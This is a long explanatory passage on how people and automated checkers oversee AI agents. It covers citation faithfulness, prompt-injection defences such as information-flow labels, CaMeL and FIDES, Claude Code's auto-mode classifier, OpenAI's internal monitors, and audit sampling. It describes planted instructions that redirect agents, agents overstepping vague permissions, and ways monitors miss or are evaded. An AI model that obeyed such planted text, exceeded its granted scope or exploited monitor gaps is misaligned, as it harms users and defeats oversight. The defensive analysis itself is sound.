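A citation can change how people judge an answer even if nobody opens the link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For some participants, the citations were random, taken from other people's questions.

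Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but still raised it compared with having none. People checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address. When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have shown people that the citations were bad, or people who already doubted an answer may have been the ones who checked.

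The chatbot in this experiment wrote its answer first, and the researchers' software then searched for pages that matched it. Even the relevant citations therefore couldn't show where the answer came from, though they might still have been useful for checking it.

### Pages read and pages cited

In real search tools, the model reads pages before answering but cites only some of them. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant sites per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models visited four and usually cited none. OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite everything they visited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI left uncited pages out of the logs, partly because 7% of the models' citations were also missing from them.

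The gap is wider in newer data. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) sent 651 questions about home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and recorded what its searches returned. On average, the searches returned 26 pages per question and the model cited three. The model may not have read all 26 closely, so 26 is an upper limit on how many it read.

Which pages get cited depends partly on chance. Chen and Koudas showed the model the same eight sources in different orders, and it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the cited pages overlapped by 15%. The model also drew on what it had learned in training. In 46% of the cases where it named a brand the user hadn't mentioned, no cited page contained that brand's name.

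These figures allow a rough estimate of how much citations help an overseer. Suppose an agent cites half of the pages it reads, and the overseer reads one cited page in ten. That is generous, since Ding and colleagues' participants only looked at addresses. The overseer then has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 chance of reading a harmful passage on one of the agent's pages. With the same recognition and action rates as before, the catch rate is 0.05 × 0.54, or 2.7%, the same as for half an hour with the full record. An overseer who read every cited page would catch 27%, but would still miss any harmful passage on an uncited page.

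### Why a citation list is not a record of influence

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *faithful* only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. Suppose the bakery's agent chooses a mill because of an enthusiastic trade blog, then looks for a more respectable source to cite and finds the mill's hygiene certificate. A buyer who opens the certificate will see that it supports the statement that the mill is certified, but won't learn that the agent chose the mill because of the blog.

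One way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026) did this in *ProvenAI* for a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, with ten documents available to the model. One of the sources the model cited had little effect on the output, while seven it hadn't cited affected it.

That result is weaker than it sounds. It comes from one question and a small model that could cite at most two sources. The influence score gives 80% of its weight to changes in the answer's words and 20% to changes in its citations, so rewording alone counts as influence. The cut-off is normally the median score, so about half of the documents will count as influential however much they affected the answer. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) offers better evidence, from agents that look up answers in a network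 of linked facts. Removing material that the agents had visited but not cited lowered their performance in every setting tested.

Removing one document at a time also takes many runs (eleven for ten documents), and it can miss influence that many documents share. If thirty of forty pages favour heat pumps, removing any one of them leaves twenty-nine, and the recommendation probably won't change. Each page would then seem to have no influence, even if the thirty together had produced the recommendation.

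Better models alone may not make citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they were trained from. Training with rewards for correct answers made no measurable difference to how faithful the agents' citations were. None of the rewards depended on whether a cited passage had actually produced the sentence it was attached to.

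Even an accurate list of sources can mislead readers about how much evidence there is. *LaunderBench* (2026) describes an agent that reports a town's founding date as "widely documented across multiple sources". Every page does give the date, so a reader who opened three of them would find three confirmations, but the pages' citations all lead back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing.

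Links are most useful for checking whether a particular source supports a particular statement. That check is worth doing because in *DeepTRACE* (2025), the research tool built on GPT-5 cited every source it listed, yet 12.5% of its statements lacked support. But *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates support from two other questions, whether any evidence contradicts the claim and whether the agent left evidence out. To answer those, a reviewer needs the pages that the agent read but didn't cite. Software can easily keep a complete list of these pages, but the reviewer would again have too much to read.

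### Telling the model which text to obey

Source marks can also be used to limit what text can do, even if no person reads them. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one input, and nothing in plain text forces it to treat them differently. Developers have tried several ways to add that distinction.

The simplest method is to mark outside text as data. Before a hotel's web page reaches the model, the software encloses the text in special markers or changes its encoding, and tells the model to treat marked text as material to work on, not instructions to follow. Developers can also train a model on examples where it should ignore commands inside the marked text.

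A more general method is to rank instructions by source, in what researchers call an *instruction hierarchy*. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues. Typically the developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a tool result. If the user asks for the cheapest suitable hotel and a web page contains an instruction to recommend a more expensive one, the agent should follow the user's request. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends this to numbered levels. An instruction at level 1 overrides one at level 2, and if two instructions have the same level, the later one takes precedence.

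Ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. That study's tests prompted models to follow as many instructions as possible and to use the levels only when instructions clashed. This is sensible when all the instructions are legitimate, but on a hotel page it would let through a planted request to enter the guest's phone number, because the user never said not to. Giving outside text no authority at all would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from following an installation guide or a colleague's task list.

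Both methods also rely on the model to follow the marks, and researchers have defeated many defences of this kind by adapting their attacks to the particular defence.

### Labels that travel with the text

*Information-flow control* puts the decision in ordinary software outside the model. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. Every piece of data carries two labels. The *integrity* label records whether the data is trusted, and the *confidentiality* label lists who may read it.

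When the model produces something new, the software has to label that too. It can't tell which inputs the model really used, for the same reason that a citation list can't show influence. So it assumes that everything in the model's input mattered, and **the output inherits the least trusted label among its inputs**. In symbols, if the output *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

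where ⊔ selects the more restrictive combination. Trusted and untrusted together give untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read *x*, and Ben, Carla and David may read *y*, only Ben and Carla may read *z*.

Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- *Trusted action*: the agent may do something consequential only if the decision came from trusted data.
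- *Permitted flow*: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose the bakery's owner asks the agent to find out about a new flour supplier. The bakery keeps its recipes in a private file that only the owner and the head baker may read. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts with the owner's request, which is trusted and contains no secrets.
2. It opens the supplier's website, which nobody at the bakery has seen before. The page is public but untrusted, so the agent's working input is now untrusted.
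3. The page contains a planted instruction to send the bakery's recipes to an address "for an allergen check". The model falls for it and opens the recipe file. The working input is now untrusted and also limited to two readers.
4. The model asks to email the file to the address. The software finds that the decision came from untrusted data and that the recipient isn't an allowed reader, so it blocks the email.

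The model was completely fooled, and the recipes stayed private. No one had to recognise the instruction.

The result in less clear-cut cases depends on how the designer combines the rules:

| The agent tries to send the recipes to | Trusted decision | Allowed reader | If one rule is enough | If both rules must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, after reading the page | No | No | Blocked | Blocked |
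| The head baker, after reading the page | No | Yes | Sent | Blocked |
| An outside consultant, at the owner's request, before reading the page | Yes | No | Sent | Blocked |
| The head baker, at the owner's request, before reading the page | Yes | Yes | Sent | Sent |

If one rule is enough, a planted instruction could make the agent send the head baker an unwanted email, which does little harm. Requiring both rules prevents that but also stops the owner from deliberately sharing the recipes with a consultant.

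A label can also be more specific than "untrusted". In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent that fetches a page from phony.com keeps that site's name in its integrity label. If the software later blocks an action, it can report which site was involved.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

After step 2, the bakery's agent has read one unknown page, so it can no longer do anything consequential, even if the page was harmless. To avoid this, designers try to let an agent use untrusted text without passing that text to the part that makes decisions.

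In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed a way to do this with two models. One plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which bases its plan on the user's request alone, builds on this arrangement. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planning model turns the request into a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it line by line. When a line needs something from a web page, the interpreter has the second, *quarantined* model extract it, then stores the result with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy.

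The tags matter because separating the models isn't enough. Suppose the owner asks the agent to look up the supplier's email address and send it the bakery's order history. The page can't add a step to the plan, but it can supply a false address, and the program would send the history to an attacker while still following the plan. With the tags, the interpreter can trace the address to an unknown page and block private data from being sent there.

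Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the agent finds along the way. This rules out tasks such as "do whatever is on my to-do list", where the agent must read the list before it can plan. FIDES is more flexible. It hides untrusted results in variables, which are named containers that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing inside. To forward three emails, for instance, the model needs only the variable's name. If it needs to read the emails, it can open the variable, but it then carries an untrusted label for the rest of the task.

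The system can also ask a quarantined model a question that allows only a fixed set of answers. If the answer must be yes or no, a planted instruction can change at most one bit of information, and a policy may allow that much influence. This stops an attacker from inserting a new command, but a single wrong bit can still do harm, such as a false "yes" when the buyer asks whether the supplier's mills are free of nuts.

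### How much protection costs

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with instructions planted in the emails, files and pages. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when its policies were on. With the policies off, every design they tried, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding text was not enough without the policy checks.

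Sources differ on how much this reduces agents' usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues say that systems like CaMeL and FIDES complete up to 30% fewer tasks. They also point out that earlier comparisons were unequal, because researchers tested the labelled agents without human help but assumed a person would approve whatever the unprotected agent asked to do.

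Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, therefore counted how many approvals each design needed. They also built a new agent, Prudentia, which knows the policies and plans around them. These are their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini model:

| | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
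| Agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

The agent without labels has to ask before every consequential action, because it can't tell which are safe. Labels let the software settle many of those cases itself. This helps human oversight, since people who see fewer prompts may have more attention for each. In a second test on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while 15% to 61% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. But the tasks in that test were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what anyone has written.

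The remaining approvals are a weak point. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would recognise and refuse any harmful action the software passed on, but Anthropic's testers rarely refused even clearly dangerous commands. The software's guarantee therefore covers only the actions it handles automatically, and protection from the others depends on the judgement of the person asked to approve them.

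Prudentia reduces the number of prompts partly by asking for *endorsement*, in which the user declares a piece of text trustworthy before the agent reads it. Suppose a colleague's email lists ten tasks. The user might otherwise have to approve ten separate actions, but with endorsement they read one email and the agent carries out the tasks. This works well when the text is short enough for a person to read. But if someone has slipped an eleventh task into the email and the user misses it, the user won't be prompted about it later.

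When the software does have to ask for approval, it could show where the request came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying labels and sources in approval prompts, because an attacker can't alter them, but they leave the design for future work. This might help, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped more harmful requests when they could also see the steps behind an action. A line such as "this address came from a website you have never used" would tell the user some of that history in a few seconds.

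### When nearly everything is untrusted

The inheritance rule only makes labels more restrictive. If an agent has a probability *u* of taking in untrusted text at each step, and nothing hides that text or lowers the label, the probability that its working input is still trusted after *n* steps is

(1 − *u*)ⁿ.

With *u* = 0.05, it falls below one half by step 14 and to about 8% by step 50. Researchers call this *label creep*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that when every piece of data ends up with every label, the labels no longer distinguish anything. The software must then block nearly every consequential action or ask a person about it, which brings back the approval prompts that labels were meant to reduce.

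Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of untrusted labels, because an agent that never reads the untrusted text keeps its trusted label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls. They used labels for sensitive data, and these labels spread in the same way. The share of calls made under a restrictive label fell when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly, and when one agent handled all the sensitive tools.

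Direct links also require more monitoring. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so going from five agents to twenty raises the number from 10 to 190. Even the ideal arrangement for each task didn't stop the labels from spreading. The simulation used no language models and had no way to lower a label, so it can't show how often real agents would get stuck. But its results suggest that rearranging agents won't be enough, and that someone or something must sometimes lower a label.

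More precise tracking would help, because many inherited labels are unnecessary. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES on 140 cases in which the suspect text had no influence on the action, and it wrongly flagged 94 of them. It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which text influenced an action only indirectly, by affecting what the agent chose to do. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a related limit for secrets. FIDES controls where an agent sends private data, but someone who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about that data. NeuroTaint, the alternative proposed in *Ghost in the Agent*, made far fewer errors on both sets of cases, but it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in a third set, which involved several sources or overlapping topics.

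*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs really affected each tool call and drops the labels of the others. On a small agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. That may be an acceptable trade-off for everyday work, but it gives up some of the certainty that made labels attractive, because an attacker could look for text whose influence the estimate misses.

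Strict separation may reduce agents' usefulness less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, predicts that better planning and programming will shrink this loss. A stronger model could write a plan that covers more of what might happen, but it still couldn't plan for a to-do list it hasn't seen.

### When the trusted source is wrong

Integrity labels record whether an outsider could have tampered with a text, not whether the text is true. The label on the forty heat pump pages would be the same whether thirty of them leaned towards heat pumps or none did. A colleague's spreadsheet counts as trusted even if it contains last year's prices. FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't cover a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's description or a model that misunderstands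 the task.

The bakery's flour contract could pass every check because the supplier is genuine, the owner has endorsed the document, and the order contains nothing secret. If the agent misreads the substitution clause, the software will still let the order go through. To catch that mistake, a person or a machine has to read the contract and consider whether a substitute could contain almonds.

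## Whether machines can do the reading while people audit

A second model could read the bakery's flour contract as quickly as the first did. It could also read every page, log and command the agent handled, while people set the rules beforehand and check a sample afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI already work roughly this way, and Anthropic has published enough detail for outsiders to follow each step of its design.

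### How Claude Code's automatic mode works

Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default in Claude Code in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Two components stand in for the user: a *probe* that scans incoming text and a *classifier* that judges proposed actions. As Anthropic describes it, the process has four steps:

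1. The agent opens a file, fetches a web page or runs a command. Before the result reaches the agent, the probe scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If it detects one, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place.
2. The agent proposes an action. The software immediately allows low-risk actions such as reading and searching files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those later.
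3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, a second pass reasons through the case and decides.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands control back to the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead.

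The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. Anthropic also removes tool results, which make up most of the text the agent reads, because planted instructions arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to upload the user's passwords to a website, the classifier never receives that instruction and can't be influenced by it. The classifier can still block the upload, because the user didn't ask for one.

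This protection also limits what the classifier can check. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The two components therefore read less than the phrase "machine review" suggests. The probe checks incoming content only for attacks, and the classifier evaluates actions but reads almost none of the pages they are based on. Catching a problem like the bakery's substitution clause would take a separate checker.

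Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. Adding the second pass reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of excessive actions missed to 17%. That 17% is only nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

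### Real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. It had a model grade each session for harm from 0 to 10 and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live business database counted as 7. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

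Auto mode may have caused some of that difference, but nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when a session involves live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work in which a severity of 7 is possible.

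The comparison also depends on how sessions came to be flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag those 63 and 937 harmless sessions in manual mode, 6.3% of flagged sessions are harmful. If they flag all 63 harmful sessions in auto mode but 2,562 harmless ones, perhaps because blocked attempts also raise flags, the share is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode or explain what triggers a flag, so its figures don't rule this out.

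A comparison by session could also be biased in the other direction, making auto mode look worse than it is. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. If auto mode sessions contain more work, each has more chances to go wrong. A fair test would randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and compare the harm per task.

Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test agents against planted instructions. The testers wrote 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would steal data, commit fraud or trick someone into giving up a password, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded when Codex's automated reviewer was on and 19.03% when it was off. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer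 soon afterwards, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

The perfect score is mostly evidence about the Claude models rather than the checkers. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the checkers had almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence of what a checker can add, since its reviewer cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 70%.

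The attackers had also refined their methods against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attacks tailored to auto mode itself might do better. Willison (2026) would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation. He worries about malicious third-party software packages, among other attacks.

### When nobody has stated the limits

An agent can also do harm without any attacker, by guessing wrongly how far its permission extends. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested that situation with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to do things like cancel jobs, restart services and delete old files. Each request had a clear purpose but left the limits vague. The researchers knew which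 items the agent was allowed to touch, so they could label every action as permitted or not.

Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the underlying file and got the same result. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.

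A later study explains most of these misses. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the excessive actions. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved.

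The user had never said that the colleague's files were off limits. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. So Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request saying which part of the system, which owner and which component the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| | Excessive actions stopped, limits unstated | Permitted actions stopped, limits unstated | Excessive actions stopped, limits stated | Permitted actions stopped, limits stated |
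|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

The three checkers provided meaningful review only with the extra sentence, because without it they stopped permitted actions at least as often as excessive ones. The agents also behaved better when they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, and none proposed an excessive action.

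Stronger checkers didn't solve the problem. With a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-pass questions, and the software treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

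The study measures what Anthropic gives up by withholding tool results. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions using the same procedure. Once the limits were stated, the models missed 9% of excessive actions, but only 2% when they could also read the results of earlier commands. The difference was greatest for cancelling jobs by number, where the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%, because only an earlier result shows whose job it is. None of those results contained planted text, so the study couldn't measure how many attacks are prevented by withholding them.

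Stating the limits is harder for a real user than it was for the researchers, who took them from the benchmark's answers. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own permission rules stopped only about 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for. A checker that asked the user about unclear limits would help, but each question would interrupt the user again, and Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many questions would be needed.

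### How OpenAI watches its own agents

OpenAI also monitors the agents that its own staff use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers. The first is a set of *activation probes*, small detectors that work from a model's internal calculations instead of its words. Next, a model reviews the agent's work, then an agent investigates, and then a further automated investigation follows. People respond after that.

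Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's main monitor has had access to nearly everything. In an earlier version of the system, GPT-5.4 Thinking received everything an agent had read and done, along with its reasoning, and more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. With that much information, a monitor can detect an agent planning to get round a restriction, which a checker given only commands might miss. But planted text or a persuasive explanation in the record could also mislead the monitor.

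The people in this system mainly see cases a machine has flagged. They judge whether the agent misbehaved and decide what to do about it. To find out what the machines miss, OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the system.

Outside testers have found weaknesses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system as it stood on 21 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the testers haven't checked the patches. In March, METR (2026), the research organisation where Rein works, described a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.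 That exercise also found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had patched by then.

### When two checkers miss the same cases

The obvious answer to an imperfect checker is to add a second one. How much that helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each misses a share *m* of harmful cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

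*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 harmful cases, the number they both miss depends on how correlated their misses are. They both miss 10 cases if their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), 55 if the correlation is 0.5, and 100 if they always miss the same cases (*ρ* = 1). With perfect correlation, the second checker adds cost without catching any more cases.

Two checkers that use similar models may well misread the flour contract in the same way, and a checker may make the same mistake as the agent. Using models from different companies, or older models alongside new ones, should reduce these shared errors. OpenAI has had several monitors read the same record.

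Using different models as checkers doesn't help when they all lack the same information. The three products that Yang and colleagues tested had checkers from three companies, and all three let most excessive actions through because nobody had stated the limits. The study doesn't report how often the checkers missed the same action, but adding a fourth company's model would do little good if the user still hadn't stated the limits.

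People and machines can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers and the automated check missed the same 110 dangerous commands, compared with about 100 expected if their errors had been unrelated. The difference is small, partly because the testers caught so few dangerous commands.

Correlated misses are also hard to detect from the checkers' own results. Suppose an organisation doesn't know how many harmful cases it has. It could borrow a method that biologists use to count fish, which is to catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one checker finds *A* harmful cases, the other finds *B*, and *C* of the cases are on both lists, the estimated total is

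*A* × *B* / *C*.

If the two checkers' misses are independent, each finds 900 of the 1,000 cases and 810 are on both lists. The estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000, which is correct. The checkers have found 990 cases between them, so the organisation can tell that ten are missing. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 855 cases are on both lists and the estimate falls to 947. The checkers have found 945 between them, so only two cases appear to be missing, when the real number is 55. As the checkers miss more of the same cases, the estimated number of missed cases falls while the real number rises, so someone has to look at cases that neither checker flagged.

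### What a random sample can show

People can't read everything the machines let through, but they can audit a random sample. This is a poor way to find a single mistake. If exactly one of 400 pages contains a harmful instruction, an auditor who reads 20 pages at random has a 5% chance of reading that page. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read 380 pages.

Sampling is much better at measuring a common problem. If 40 of the 400 pages share a fault, 20 random pages have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. More generally, if a failure affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases are all clean is

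(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of cases are failures, the chance of finding none in 300 random cases is about 5%. So an auditor who reads 300 random cases and finds no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* cases with no failure is 3/*n*.

Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 39 seconds to judge an action with its full log. At that pace, 300 cases take a little over three hours, which a company can easily manage each month. But even if all 300 are clean, the failure rate could still be just under 1%, or almost 100 failures a month for an agent that takes 10,000 actions. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, auditors would need 30,000 clean cases, which would take about 325 hours to review.

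The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60% of failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean cases is about 1.7%. If they can't recognise a kind of failure at all, such as a recommendation shifted by slanted reading, no number of apparently clean cases can show that it is rare.

The same rule helps interpret Anthropic's 720 failed attacks. If they were 720 independent random cases, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4%. But the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a scenario that fails once will probably fail again. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Even that limit applies only to attacks like those the testers wrote, since real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

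An audit has to include documents the machine left out as well as those it flagged. A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron shows why. It tested a computer system that held about 40,000 documents for a large lawsuit. The lawyers wanted to find at least 75% of the documents relevant to each question. They kept revising their searches until they believed they had, but on average they had found about 20%.

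The lawyers couldn't see the problem from their search results, because about four in five of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Blair and Maron discovered it by sampling documents that the searches hadn't returned and asking the lawyers to judge those too. The system matched exact words, and many relevant documents used words that the lawyers hadn't thought of. Today's models handle different wording far better, so a modern search would probably find much more than 20%. But an overseer who looks only at flagged cases, and finds most of the flags sensible, still can't tell how much was missed, just as those lawyers couldn't.

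### Planting cases with known answers

Serious failures are rare, so random samples contain few of them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any. Samples of that size contain far too few harmful actions to measure how often a reviewer catches them.

Airports have the same difficulty, since hardly any bags contain a bomb. Many use software that inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. If the screener reports the object, the software shows that it was a test. If not, it records a miss. Managers can then estimate how often screeners catch threats without having to wait for a real one.

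The canaries that Mitchell and colleagues recommend apply the same idea to agents. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting. Apollo then tested it on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

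Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Any set of planted cases has a similar limit. A bakery could plant fifty fake payment requests in its agent's records and catch them all, but learn nothing about its chance of catching a substitution clause. Random samples can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected, so organisations need both planted cases and random samples.

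Planted cases should also test the whole system, including the human reviewers at the end. Suppose the first automated layer flags 90% of planted attacks, a second layer passes on 80% of those, and the human reviewer recognises 70% of what arrives. The whole system then catches only about half of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50). A company that reports only how often its monitor raises a flag leaves out the later steps, where a correct warning can still be dropped or missed.

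The breast screening research suggests that planted cases may not make reviewers much better, but an organisation can use them to check whether its reviewers are reliable.

### What people still decide

When machines check each action, people make fewer decisions, but each one affects more of the agent's work. The most valuable decision seems to be what the agent may access or change. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one accurate sentence about these limits helped more than a stronger checker. A colleague can also read that sentence in seconds and review it properly, which nobody can do with a 150,000-word record.

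People also choose which actions to keep for themselves. In the accounts that Vorwerck collected, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads every review of a colleague's code before the agent sends it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most. Still, they reserved similar actions, those that reach other people or could damage live systems. The Gusto engineer, who says "you're still responsible for what happens," weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

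After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the user has to decide about a task they may not have looked at for hours. They have to settle cases where the agent's choices conflicted with the classifier's, and they know less about the work than if they had followed it throughout. If they approve the next command just to get the agent moving again, they defeat the purpose of the classifier. A short account of what the agent tried, which limit it ran into and which instruction the classifier relied on would help the user make a better decision.

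Finally, people decide how many failures they will accept and what to do when an audit finds more, because an audit that only produces a report protects nobody. The bakery's owner might accept one wrong delivery date in a hundred but not a single undisclosed nut risk. If a sample of past orders then included a supplier whose terms allow substitutions, the owner could stop the agent from ordering flour until someone had read every supplier's terms. A machine can search those terms in minutes.

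## Who answers for text that nobody read

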